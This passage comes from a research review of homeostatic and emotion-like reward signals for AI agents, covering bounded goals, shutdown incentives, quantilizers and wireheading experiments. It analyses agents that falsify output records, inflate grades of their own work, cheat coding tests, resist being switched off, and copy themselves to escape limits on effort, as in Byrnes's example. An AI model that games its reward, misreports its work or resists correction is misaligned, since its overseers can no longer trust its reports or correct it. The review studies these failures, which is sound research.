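Mopgar also tested whether the elaborate prompts mattered by comparing the full system with the same language model given a plain summary of four past losses. Both versions picked up 11 echoes of those losses when presented with a simulated nurse whose situation resembled several of them. The full system also produced ten phrases that distinguished the nurse from its own past, while the plain version produced none. Mopgar presents this as strong evidence for the system. But the full system's prompt asks the agent whether what it notices comes from earlier losses or belongs to the person in front of it, so these phrases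 may just be answers to that question.

The stories also made the agent perform worse in some situations. In a simulated crisis-support service, the agent learned that a caller had died after their conversation. It was then so careful and quiet with the next caller that he asked whether it was listening. This resembles how frustration carried over from one runway to the next in Bower's rats, except that nothing makes the agent's story wear off.

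Mopgar measured how long the effect lasted by having the same mildly distressed person return after each of four losses. On a scale where 0 is low dread and 1 is medium, the agent's average dread rose from 0.25 to 0.75 after the first loss and stayed there. It fell to 0.50 after conversations with three people who said the agent had helped them, but remained at 0.75 after three neutral conversations. Each figure averages four responses from a single run, so one changed answer accounts for the whole improvement.

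Mopgar does not want dread to return to its starting level, because he thinks that would mean the agent had forgotten the loss. This is a reasonable aim for memory, but a self-correcting signal would return to that level. An agent that becomes permanently more cautious after each failure could eventually refuse to do anything. Mopgar saw no build-up of caution over four losses, but leaves open what would happen after many more.

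### Whether a negative state corrects failure

A negative state can prompt an agent to change its behavior after a failure and signal when to stop changing it. These systems are better at prompting change than at signaling when to stop. Stress made Tiwari's agent learn faster, but the stress persisted after recovery. Chronic pain drove exploration but did not respond to success, and a story of past harm stayed in the prompt. Coupled distress is the best example of a signal that did both, because feeding a hungry partner removed the reason to feed it.

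Even a signal that fades on time does not show the agent what to change. Suppose an irritable packing agent gives up on a jammed conveyor and chooses at random between clearing the jam, sitting idle and entering a false count. If only clearing the jam restores its reward, it will learn to do that. If entering a false count also restores the reward and takes less effort, irritability will have helped it discover how to cheat.

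The grid and bandit experiments could not reveal this problem. Their agents could get food only by reaching it and points only by choosing a rewarding option, so more exploration could waste time but could not lead to a false success. Language models have many more ways to appear successful. *ai emotions and aligned behavior* reported that they act more rashly in negative states and make poorer decisions when desperate. This is compatible with the success of the stressed pole-balancer, which also departed from its usual behaviour under pressure but could look successful only by keeping the pole upright.

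## Whether a bounded goal makes an agent safer

Suppose an artificial packer had learned its two-sided penalty perfectly and always aimed for 100 boxes. Whether that would make it less dangerous depends on where dangerous behaviour comes from. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, thinks much of it comes from goals with no upper limit. His main statement of the case is the essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, which condenses blog posts he wrote from 2017 onwards. In outline, the argument runs:

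1. Agents take extreme actions when their goals always reward more.
2. A goal with an optimal zone does not always reward more, because going past the zone lowers the reward.
3. An agent that pays for excess therefore has less reason to gain power and resources, or to resist people who want to stop it.

Pihlakas argues that an agent needs a penalty for going past its goal as well as a cap on its reward. He takes this idea from biology, where too much of a good thing harms the same need that the right amount serves.

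### Several needs at once

Pihlakas also thinks that a safe agent needs several such goals. Eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink, so an agent should have to satisfy all its needs together. He suggests a simple formula:

reward = −[w₁(target₁ − actual₁)² + w₂(target₂ − actual₂)² + …]

Each weight w sets the importance of one need. The squares make one large deviation worse than several small ones. Suppose a robot should spend ten hours packing and ten hours maintaining the conveyor, but has only ten hours. If both weights are 1, an even split gives a reward of −(25 + 25) = −50, while spending all ten hours on packing gives −100. If the reward were the sum of the hours worked, the two plans would be equally good.

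The formula also makes the robot switch tasks. After six hours of packing and two of maintenance, another hour of packing would improve the reward by 7 points, while another hour of maintenance would improve it by 15. Pihlakas expects this to keep an agent in a "golden middle way", since extreme effort on one need would leave the others unmet. An agent that has met all its needs can rest.

How well this works depends on the weights. If maintenance had a hundredth of the weight of packing, the robot would do best to spend about six minutes of the ten hours on it. The formula would still include every need, but the robot would hardly be satisfying them all.

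A squared penalty is mildest close to its target, which is awkward for safety goals. Pihlakas proposes including the number of people harmed as one of the variables, with a target of zero. With equal weights, a packer would lose 100 points for falling 10 boxes short and only 1 point for injuring somebody. The designer would have to give injuries an enormous weight or absolute priority. Pihlakas discusses both options and warns that absolute priority can cause extreme losses elsewhere.

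The penalty grows without limit as the agent gets further from its target. Pihlakas acknowledges in *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* (2025) that squared goals are bounded only from above, and that an agent with a badly chosen target may do a lot of damage trying to reach it. Suppose somebody sets the packer's target at 1,000 boxes in a warehouse that can handle 140. At 140 boxes, one more would be worth about 1,720 points, so the packer would sacrifice almost anything else for it. A rival could exploit the same weakness by pushing one of the agent's variables far out of range.

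A goal that always rewards getting more can lead to extreme actions, but so can a bounded goal that the agent cannot reach, which is a problem for the first premise. Pihlakas calls an unreachable goal a kind of negative utility monster, because it stays furthest from satisfied and so takes up all the agent's attention. He says an agent must sometimes give up on a need, but the formula has no rule for when to do so.

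### Hormetic alignment

*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry et al., 2025) proposes a different curve, in which the value of an action depends on how often the agent has recently done it. The curve is based on *hormesis*, a pattern in which a small dose helps and a large one harms. The paper cites an analysis of 12 studies that found a lower risk of depression in people who drank up to 600 millilitres of coffee a day and a higher risk in those who drank more.

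Solomon and Corbit's *opponent-process theory* offers one explanation of how repetition turns a benefit into a harm. According to the theory, a pleasant event causes a short, strong positive reaction, followed by a weaker, longer negative one. The negative reactions build up if the event is repeated before they fade. Someone may enjoy one sweet, but by the twentieth in an hour, the built-up negative reactions outweigh the pleasure.

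Henry and colleagues simulate this with equations that pharmacologists use for repeated doses of a drug. Each paperclip an agent makes is a dose, and the reactions are those of the people it works for. The positive reaction draws on a store that drains at 2% per minute, and the negative one on a store that drains at 0.4% per minute. If the agent makes f paperclips per minute indefinitely, the net effect settles at

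net effect = x²/(1 + x²) − 3y²/(c² + y²)

where x = f/0.02 and y = f/0.004. The constant c determines how much has to build up before the negative reaction becomes strong. With c = 12.4, the formula gives these values:

| Paperclips per hour | Positive reaction | Negative reaction | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.03 | +0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.25 | +0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
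| 3 | 0.86 | 1.51 | −0.65 |

The example is a small office that needs about 0.9 paperclips an hour, which is also the best rate in the table. Any rate above about 1.5 does more harm than good, and Henry and colleagues call this threshold the *hormetic limit*. In a second scenario, the office occasionally needs five paperclips at once. The best batch is then five and the limit is about 12, after which the agent has to wait for the negative reaction to fade.

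The paper gives c as 9.2 for the steady rate and 12.4 for the batch. These two values may be swapped, because the formula makes the paper's best rate harmful with 9.2 but reproduces both the best rate and the limit with 12.4.

Henry and colleagues adjusted c until the best rate matched what the office needed, so the example shows that the curve can store a limit people already know. To find limits for other behaviours, an agent would look up similar behaviours in a database and ask people when it found none. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that simple ways of measuring similarity may fail for very unfamiliar behaviours, and that some settings of the model produce no limit.

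The negative reaction resembles fatigue more closely than a surplus penalty does, because it builds up with repetition and wears off with rest. But it also levels off, so the net effect never falls below −2, however many paperclips the agent makes. If a designer added a task reward of 0.1 for each paperclip per hour, the agent's total reward would be positive above about 20 paperclips an hour and would keep rising as the agent sped up. Pihlakas's squared penalty would eventually outweigh a reward like that.

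An agent could also stay within its limit by choosing actions it seldom needs to repeat. Making 1,000 paperclips means repeating one behaviour 1,000 times, but the agent has to build a paperclip factory only once. The limit does not apply to the factory's output unless the database attributes that output to the agent.

### The value of being sure

A bounded agent has a reason to gather resources even when it is exactly on target because, as with the two-sided penalty, it gains by making its results more certain. Suppose a packer with Pihlakas's formula, a target of 100 boxes and a weight of 1 fills exactly 100 boxes on most shifts. On 1% of shifts, a breakdown reduces its output to zero and it loses 10,000 points, which averages to 100 points per shift.

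If the packer cuts the risk to 0.1%, it gains 90 points per shift. Cutting it to 0.01% gains another 9, and cutting it to 0.001% gains another 0.9. Further cuts always gain something, but the gains shrink quickly and can never total more than 100 points. If each improvement also lost the packer 5 points per shift by taking resources from other needs, the packer would stop after two.

Pihlakas gives a similar answer to the worry that an agent would wall off its paperclips to protect them. He argues that at some point, building the wall higher is a poor use of resources that other goals need. He applies the same reasoning to safety. An AI with an unlimited desire to be certain that it was safe might spend the universe's resources on checking.

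The reply holds only if the agent must give up something it cares about to get extra security. If the packer could take control of the building's power supply without giving up anything, even a gain of 0.9 points would be worth having. A bounded goal limits how much an agent would give up for power, but this offers little protection if the agent can gain power by giving up very little, as a very capable agent might.

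### Switching the agent off

Pihlakas expects homeostatic agents to be easier to stop and correct. An agent that has met its targets has nothing urgent left to protect, and if its designers build it to assume that targets may change, it has little reason to plan far ahead. He would also give it goals such as being agreeable and not harming its operators, though it could still offer a few honest arguments against an order.

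Whether an agent resists depends on what it expects to earn if it keeps running and what it expects if it does not. A peak in the reward curve settles neither. Consider three agents that all do best at 100 boxes:

- The first has Pihlakas's formula, so its reward is never above zero. If it expects zero after someone switches it off, it has nothing to lose. It may even want someone to switch it off, since that would end its penalties.
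- The second has the two-sided penalty from the packing example and earns 100 points on a perfect shift. Switching it off costs it 100 points for every shift it would have worked, so it has a reason to resist.
- The third has Pihlakas's formula but cares about the warehouse's output even when it is not running. If nobody else would do the packing, switching it off means a shortfall of 100 boxes, or 10,000 points, on every future shift. It has the strongest reason of all to resist.

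The designer could make the first agent resist just by adding 100 points to its reward for each shift it works. This would not change its best output.

Changing a target raises a similar problem. If the packer scores the future by its present target of 100, lowering the target to 60 will look like a loss of 1,600 points per shift. If it scores each shift by whatever target applies at the time, it will have no reason to resist the change, but it may try to persuade people to set easy targets. Pihlakas wants an agent that neither resists changes nor causes them, and says the details still need work and testing. His essay plausibly describes a cooperative agent, but a bounded goal is not enough to produce one.

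### A helper that never rests

In a comment under the essay, Byrnes describes an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It will not build a fortress around the bin, because the tiny gain in certainty is not worth the effort. But it could rent a server, copy its program there and delete the part that makes it lazy. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the probability of 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%, with no further effort from the original. Byrnes compares this to a person who takes a stimulant because they cannot concentrate well enough to keep a desk job.

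He does not think that extra needs would help. If the AI also wanted lunch, it could eat while its copy built the fortress.

Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, and regards homeostasis as only one of several properties that a safe agent needs. However, he says that making the copy would have a drawback for the original agent, which would be responsible for whatever the copy did. A properly designed helper would also have several needs of its own and respect those of its maker, so it would stop building the fortress when the work began to take resources from something else. Somebody who orders 100 paperclips also usually wants to take them away and use them, rather than keep 100 in a bin forever.

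The last point is good advice on how to specify tasks. The point about responsibility is weaker, since legal liability influences an agent only if the agent cares about the consequences. The claim that a proper helper would be moderate also assumes that the first agent would want to build a proper one, which Byrnes doubts.

How well the emotional scheme works depends largely on what the fatigue signal measures. If it measures the packer's own effort, the packer can avoid fatigue by getting a helper to do the work. If it counts every box that leaves the warehouse, the helper's surplus boxes also add to the packer's fatigue, so the packer has no reason to order a surplus. Even then, the signal does not discourage the use of a helper that packs no boxes and spends its time making the count more secure.

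### Limiting effort

Some proposals limit how hard an agent tries without changing its goal. In *Laziness in AI* (2022), Henage observes that no lazy person has ever tried to take over the world, and suggests penalising an AI for hard work, especially hard work right now. Half of what the AI could still gain would always depend on taking it easy for the next hour, so it would secure 50% of the total after one relaxed hour, 75% after two and 87.5% after three.

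These weights halve every hour, so the agent is extremely short-sighted. A plan that began with ten hours of hard work would lose more than 99.9% of the total, whatever it achieved afterwards. That would rule out most schemes for gaining power and most useful projects. It would not rule out Byrnes's copied program if the agent could set it up without exceeding the limit on work.

Jon Garcia, commenting on Henage's post, suggests measuring effort in energy. If an AI wanted to see people smile, it could say something friendly or wire up their facial muscles, and the wiring would take far more energy. This measure discourages a harmful plan only if the plan takes more energy than the harmless alternative, and entering a false count takes less energy than packing 40 boxes.

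A *quantilizer* limits effort by choosing at random among the better actions instead of always taking the best. Suppose a designer collects 1,000 plans of the kind people would ordinarily try, and the agent scores them and picks one at random from the top 100. If the highest-scoring plan is disastrous, a maximiser will choose it every time, while the quantilizer will choose it 1% of the time. Picking from all 1,000 plans would reduce that to 0.1%, but the chosen plan would be worse on average.

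A quantilizer that chooses at random from the top tenth of a collection of ordinary plans can make any plan at most ten times as likely as it was in that collection. This helps when disasters are rare in the collection, even if the agent can't recognise them. Unlike a two-sided penalty, a quantilizer needs no target amount, but its safety depends on the collection.

Another commenter, Garrett Baker, objects that developers of a quantilizer would still have to make sure that training had given it the intended goal, that it could not do anything very complex or clever, and that small risks add up. In his example, building a bomb takes ten steps, and each action has a 0.1% chance of being the next step. The agent would finish the bomb after 10,000 actions on average, and almost certainly within 20,000. The calculation assumes that nobody notices the half-built bomb. An agent that chose whole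 plans at random, instead of single actions, would avoid assembling a bomb by accident, but would still face a small risk each time it chose a plan.

Developers might also be able to satisfy an agent's unwanted desires, if doing so takes few resources. Suppose training has left a coding agent wanting a high test score for its own sake. Honest work would earn it 70 points. Cheating would earn it 100, but there is a 10% chance that somebody notices and gives it zero, so the average is 90. If the developers promise it 100 points whatever it does, and it wants no more than 100, it has nothing to gain by cheating.

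The promise of free points fails if the agent's desire has no limit, because even with 100 free points, cheating would still earn it 20 more than not cheating. It also fails if the agent doesn't believe the developers or worries that they will later change their minds. And it could backfire if the agent worked because it wanted points, since an agent that gets all its points for doing nothing has no reason to write the program. Satisfying a desire is therefore most likely to work when the desire is small and the agent has some other reason to do its job.

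### Whether trained laziness would last

All these proposals assume that developers can give an agent the intended limits and that the limits will hold. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they probably would not hold in a very capable AI. It accepts that developers could train a language model to talk and act like a lazy, easily satisfied person and, at great expense, build practice problems that penalised it for doing more than a task required. But it predicts that the result would be a "surface patch" that would stop working as developers pushed the AI to solve problems as hard as curing cancer.

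The main reason it gives is that pushing the world in one direction is a simpler plan than pushing it a little and stopping at the right point, without building anything that pushes harder or trying too hard to get the amount exactly right. Training should therefore tend to find the simpler plan, and an AI that could modify itself should tend to return to it.

Laziness also doesn't imply modest desires. The supplement describes offering a lazy person a friendly genie that grants wishes and lists every side effect in advance. Many people who claim to have no great ambitions might then consider wiping out malaria. On this view, they leave the world alone because changing it is hard, and a more capable mind would find it easier. An agent is also still unsatisfied if even one of its desires is unsatisfied, so bounding 19 of its goals and overlooking the twentieth may not make it much safer.

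These are predictions, and the supplement reports no experiment. The argument from simplicity is hard to assess, because a thermostat is also simple and doesn't make a room as hot as possible. Pihlakas makes this point about control theory, which includes the idea of "too much" from the start. The disagreement may really be about what happens when a controller is also intelligent enough to redesign itself, and nobody has much experience with such controllers.

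One of Pihlakas's readers suggests building moderation into a model's training rather than adding it afterwards. Developers usually train a model on one problem at a time, which rewards it for putting all its effort into that problem. They could instead give it five very different tasks and make it divide its time among them, so that it gets used to deciding when it has done enough. The reader offers no results, but a developer could test this fairly cheaply.

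### Gridworld tests

Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, tested whether existing agents can learn bounded goals. The agents moved around a walled field of 25 squares. In one task they collected food. In another they lost points whenever they had eaten too little or too much, and in a third the same penalty applied to both food and drink.

He used three standard learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, each with three kinds of neural network. He trained each agent for about a million steps, tested it for 100 episodes of 400 steps, and repeated the whole process 100 times. He also tested the language model GPT-4o mini, an agent that moved at random, and a program with handwritten rules. The table gives average scores when the layout of the field changed between episodes.

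| Task | Random moves | Trained agents | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect food | 0.85 | 0.50 to 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food in range | −90.75 | −92.35 to −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink in range | −181.76 | −184.61 to −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The best trained agents and the language model collected food almost perfectly. When they had to keep the amount of food within a range, none did noticeably better than moving at random. The handwritten rules show that the task was possible. When the layout never changed, the best trained agent improved to −72.91, still far below the 8.20 the rules achieved.

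The result for GPT-4o mini comes from a single trial, with one practice episode and one test. Pihlakas also used the algorithms mostly unmodified, so adapting them to the task might improve the results. Other researchers have trained agents to regulate two resources, including Laurencon and colleagues in their square arena. Their agent earned reward for reducing its drive, whereas Pihlakas's agents received a penalty while they were out of range, and this difference may have affected the results.

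Having two needs also makes exploration harder. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) describes a gridworld in which an agent can bring one internal level to its set point by staying where the matching resource is plentiful, but its other levels fall while it stays there. As the title indicates, modular agents handled this conflict better.

These results are a reason for designers to test whether an agent has learned its bounded goal before relying on it. Average scores may not be enough, because Pihlakas saw some agents do well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%.

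### Language models that run away

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid and asked language models only for numbers. At each step, the model read its current internal level and decided how much to consume. Random events also pushed the level up or down. The model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed, but lost 10 points for every unit of deviation whenever the level was more than 10 units from its target. In a harder version, it had to manage two independent levels. The paper tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model.

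Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to control. With two, they often started well but then lost control of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps. It then consumed more and more of the second resource, and by step 100 that level was 227 units above its target.

In another, much worse run, GPT-4o mini took 5 more units of the second resource almost every time it consumed it. By step 99 it was taking 325 units, and the level was 10,984 above a target of 100. It gained 325 points for consumption at that step and lost about 110,000 for excess, so a model that was only maximising its total reward would have stopped long before.

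A third task had no upper limit but rewarded balance. The models could divide ten units per step between two totals, which started at 110 and 120, and each extra unit was worth less than the last. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon put everything into the first total, ending with 1,076 and 154. Under the benchmark's formula, that harvest was worth about 254 points, while an even split would have been worth 337. The model also incurred large penalties for imbalance. GPT-4o mini made the same mistake in a run with a prompt that described balance as beneficial.

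Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. A model may continue the pattern of its own recent answers instead of responding to the situation, which would fit the steady increases of 5. It may fall back on assuming that more reward is better, or its training may have taught it to add up goals in a way that favours extremes. They also suggest that a long, repetitive task might put a model into a state something like stress, boredom or fatigue, though they advise caution with such words. If that were right, fatigue would have made the models less moderate, whereas a fatigue signal is meant to make an agent more moderate.

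The researchers chose these runs to illustrate the failures and do not report an overall failure rate. Both models are small and date from 2024, and much more capable models have since appeared, so the results are weak evidence of what current agents would do. The models also only read about their rewards in a prompt, and training a model on a two-sided penalty might give a different result. The tests do establish that an agent can have a clearly bounded goal in its instructions, act on it for 40 steps and then behave as if the goal had no bound.

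### Competition with unbounded agents

Even a bounded agent that worked would have to survive among agents without such limits. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* lists the open risk that, if other developers do not adopt bounded goals, their systems may gain power and dominate the cooperative ones, which do not try to gain as much. According to the book's supplement, companies are likely to avoid lazy AI because persistent agents earn more money.

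Pihlakas hopes that bounded agents will make up for some of this by cooperating better, since an agent that can have enough shares more easily. He also hopes that a well-chosen middle position will keep them from being too easy to exploit. Neither hope addresses the case of a customer who just wants more output. If one packer stops at 100 boxes and a rival fills 140 at the same price, a warehouse with a backlog will hire the rival.

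The disadvantage is smaller when the customer wants a fixed amount. A shop that has ordered 100 boxes has no use for another 40, and somebody who asks an agent to fix a bug does not want it to rewrite the rest of the program. Developers could bound the goals of agents that do this kind of work without losing much business. The pressure against limits is strongest in work such as trading or scientific research, where a better result is nearly always worth having. Agents in those fields would also have the most to gain from extra money, computing power and influence.

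## How an agent can escape the penalty

An agent with a two-sided penalty does best when the penalty is zero, and doing the expected amount of work is only one way to get it there. An artificial packer could also:

- reset its internal state, for example by setting its fatigue counter back to zero after a shift of 140 boxes
- repeat a cheap action that brings relief, for example by jamming the conveyor again and again because its irritability falls each time it clears a jam
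- misreport its performance, for example by entering 100 boxes in the record after packing 60

Resetting and misreporting are forms of *tampering*, in which the agent changes the state or signal that determines its reward instead of doing the task. Many researchers call this *wireheading*, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains. Repeated relief is different because the jams are real and the packer does clear them, but the designer has rewarded the wrong thing.

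*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes changing a reward function from changing its input. A packer changes the function if it rewrites its fatigue weight from 2 to 0, but only the input if it resets the counter or falsifies the record.

### When the record differs from the work

With a fatigue weight of 2 and an irritability weight of 1, the packer earns 20 points for a jammed shift of 60 boxes and 60 points for an excessive shift of 140. If the program reads the count from a record the packer can edit, the packer can enter 100 and earn 100 points in both cases. A plain reward per box would only give the packer a reason to overstate the count, but the two-sided penalty also gives it a reason to hide a surplus. Its supervisor could then see a perfect record while unwanted boxes pile up.

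A packer that could always fill exactly 100 boxes would earn no extra reward by lying, but honest work sometimes falls short.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a general version of this argument. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, one action always produces a reading of 1, and honest work never averages more than 0.8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that manipulates the reading at every step earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it works honestly for one step and manipulates the reading from then on, it earns an average of at most 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. The honest step reduces its average total by at least 0.2, whatever the discount factor. Capping the reward does not remove this incentive, because manipulation only has to produce a higher reading than honest work does.

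*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes short-circuiting a reward signal as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Africa and Ting also trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade was the reward, one model's grades for its news summaries rose close to 1, but the summaries scored only about 0.05 on an outside measure. The same model's summaries scored about 0.20 on that measure when it was used as the reward instead.

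Control over the reward explains only part of this inflation. For summaries, the gap between grade and score was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on it. Part of the 0.55 gap may come from the scoring method, which counts words shared with a reference summary and so can underrate a good summary that uses different words.

### A button that empties every need

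In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested what happens when a homeostatic agent can reset its own needs. The agents faced two tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. A quick success earns almost 1 point, a slower one earns less, and failure earns nothing.

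The agent also has three needs, each a number between 0 and 1. The need to explore falls by 0.1 when the agent sees a view that is new in that episode. The need to grasp falls to zero when it picks up the key, and the need to open falls to zero when it opens the door. All three grow by a fixed amount at every step. The agent earns a drive-reduction reward for meeting them, based on this drive:

drive = explore² + grasp² + open²

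Each need starts at 0.5, so the starting drive is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. Picking up the key immediately would earn the agent about 0.25.

MiniGrid gives agents a seventh action, "done", which normally has no effect in these tasks. Metoyer changed it to set all three needs to zero. An agent that chooses "done" on its first step immediately earns 0.75 without getting any closer to the goal.

The agents trained with PPO for two million steps. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end of training. In the table, normalisation means rescaling the advantages in each small batch of experience to the same average and spread.

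| Task and growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In total, agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset button and in 71 of 80 without it. In the first row's setting, agents with only the task reward solved it in 11 of 20 runs. Agents that also had needs solved it in all 20, but in only 1 when the reset button was added. An internal signal that helps an agent learn can therefore become worse than no signal if the agent can satisfy it directly.

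Unlike the rats, the agents did not press the button obsessively. In the slow-growth DoorKey runs, they pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps, less often than the 14% that random choice among seven actions would give. With faster growth, they pressed it on 19% to 27%. In all four settings, their needs stayed close to zero throughout and their behaviour remained almost random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and they usually wandered until time was nearly up.

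### Why solving was still worth more

Without discounting, drive-reduction rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. Since the drive cannot be negative, the total cannot exceed the starting drive of 0.75, however often the agent presses the button. The same limit holds with discounting, which can be shown by regrouping the terms of the sum as Keramati and Gutkin did in their equivalence proof.

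An agent that fails the task can therefore earn at most 0.75 in an episode. Suppose another agent presses the button once and then follows a typical 17-step route through DoorKey, while its needs grow by 1/160 per step. It earns 0.75 for the press and loses about 0.03 as its needs grow back. With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal adds about 0.82, for a total of about 1.54.

Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task. With the reset available, the best solution Metoyer considered earned at least 1.46 on every layout and included one or two presses. The trained DoorKey agents averaged only 0.69 to 0.72, close to the most they could earn without solving the task. Without the reset, for every layout and growth rate used in training, some solution also earned more than 0.75. At the fastest rate, 1/20, the shortest path did not always earn that much, but dropping the key and picking it up again along the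 way raised the total to at least 0.966.

An agent that maximized its reward would therefore have pressed the button once or twice and gone on to the goal, rather than abandoning the task. Africa and Ting describe a different problem, in which manipulating the signal is the best policy.

The limit on total relief does not apply to the two-sided penalty, which is a level penalty. If a jam holds a packer to 60 boxes for 100 shifts, the packer loses 40 points to irritability on every shift. Keeping the signal at zero would save it 4,000 points. With a drive-reduction reward based on the same signal, it could gain at most 40 points from resets.

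### Why the agents did not learn to solve

Most of the agents found the goal early in training. Half of the 80 DoorKey agents with the reset had reached it by about step 27,000, and only one never did. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to reach it regularly before their performance declined. Most of the others seem to have found it by chance and never learned how to reach it reliably.

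Metoyer offers an explanation but does not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the button about once every seven steps, so it may already collect most of the available relief. It gets this relief often but rarely reaches the goal, so when the learner rescales each batch, the many small rewards may obscure the occasional large one.

Another possible reason, based on the reward formula, is that the button removes most of the guidance that the needs provided. Without the reset, picking up the key and opening the door each earn around 0.25 or more, which guides the agent towards the goal. At the slower growth rate, the need to grasp reaches only 0.044 seven steps after a reset, so picking up the key then earns about 0.002. In a related experiment, agents whose needs never grew back learned about as quickly as those whose needs did, which suggests that the one-time rewards for the key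 and door provided most of the guidance.

Losing this guidance cannot explain the whole failure, though. If it did, agents with the button would have done about as well as those with only the task reward, but they did much worse.

### Relief that repeats

Some agents without a reset button learned to drop the key and pick it up again, which each time relieved their need to grasp. In DoorKey with normalisation, none of 20 agents ended up doing this at a growth rate of 1/160, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

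The habit brought the agents no net relief. Each pick-up only returned what the agent had lost as its need to grasp grew, while its other needs went unmet. If the needs to explore and open both reach 1 while the need to grasp stays at zero, the drive is 2 and the total relief is 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. In a later replay of agents trained at the fastest rate, total relief was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode.

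A limit on total reward does make this kind of repetition less rewarding. When Metoyer instead gave agents a fixed bonus for every such event, unconnected to any need, they picked up the key about 297 times per episode and earned 77 points. All 20 agents developed this habit even though normalisation was off, a setting in which no agent with ordinary needs did. In KeyCorridor, agents with ordinary needs repeated pick-ups early in training, but almost all had stopped by the end.

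A designer could similarly make each jam the packer causes raise its irritability by at least as much as clearing the jam lowers it. The packer would then gain no net relief from jamming the conveyor deliberately.

### Limits of the study

Metoyer, the study's only author, used small neural networks, two simple tasks and one learning algorithm, PPO, with mostly fixed settings. PPO gives agents a small bonus for behaving unpredictably. The failing agents behaved almost randomly, so a smaller bonus might have changed the result, but Metoyer did not try one.

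Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the main rounds of training and reported all the outcomes. Of 23 hypotheses, 9 were unsupported, including a prediction that agents would keep repeating pick-ups in KeyCorridor. Metoyer reported when the predictions were fixed, but there is no independent timestamp. The lack of a timestamp matters less for a difference as large as 2 of 80 against 71 of 80 than for a small one. Metoyer calculated the rewards for the sampled layouts after the experiments, and assumed an agent that can see the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven area.

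The most important limitation for the two-sided scheme is that the ideal level of every need was zero. No need could fall below zero, so an agent could never explore or grasp too much, and the experiment included nothing like a penalty for excess. If the ideal level were 0.5, a button that emptied every need would create a new deviation, so a successful reset would have to put each need exactly at that level.

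### Noisy televisions and drugs

Researchers working on curious agents had met a similar problem years earlier. A common way to make an agent curious is to reward it for errors in predicting what it will see next, which encourages it to visit unfamiliar places. In a thought experiment called the *noisy TV problem*, the agent finds a television that changes channels at random. It can never predict the next picture, so it may keep watching for the reward.

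In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put this television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Without the television, curious agents typically learned to reach the goal, while agents with only the task reward never found it. The television drastically slowed the curious agents' learning, though some eventually reached the goal consistently.

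Like Metoyer's reset, the television lets the agent earn internal reward at any time without making progress. Random channels can supply prediction errors forever, though, while the relief from resetting needs has a limit. The comparison suggests that this limit alone offers little protection.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the first proposed remedy to 1991. That remedy rewards a *reduction* in prediction error over time, much as homeostatic agents are rewarded for reducing their drive. An agent that watches random channels then earns nothing in the long run, because its predictions never improve. Such a remedy doesn't prevent Metoyer's reset, because pressing the button does lower the drive.

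A curiosity signal can also be worse than none. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), agents carried the television through a maze and could watch it at any time. Only one of the curiosity methods tested did better than an ordinary PPO agent without curiosity.

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) took drug addiction as their model in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They drew on a theory that cocaine produces a positive temporal-difference error that learning cannot cancel, so the animal values the drug more and more.

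Behzadan and colleagues added a "drug" fruit to the video game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. In the strongest version, the drug earned six times as much as an ordinary seed but made the snake eight units longer instead of one, leaving it less room to move. Agents ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. They also scored lower than agents in a game where the drug had no effect.

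The experiment is only weak evidence of addiction. The drug gave an ordinary large reward, which an agent can learn to expect, rather than an error that learning cannot cancel. Behzadan and colleagues say this version met their mathematical conditions for addiction, but by their formula the drug would have had to be worth more than 55 seeds on that grid to meet them.

### Charging for the reset or blocking it

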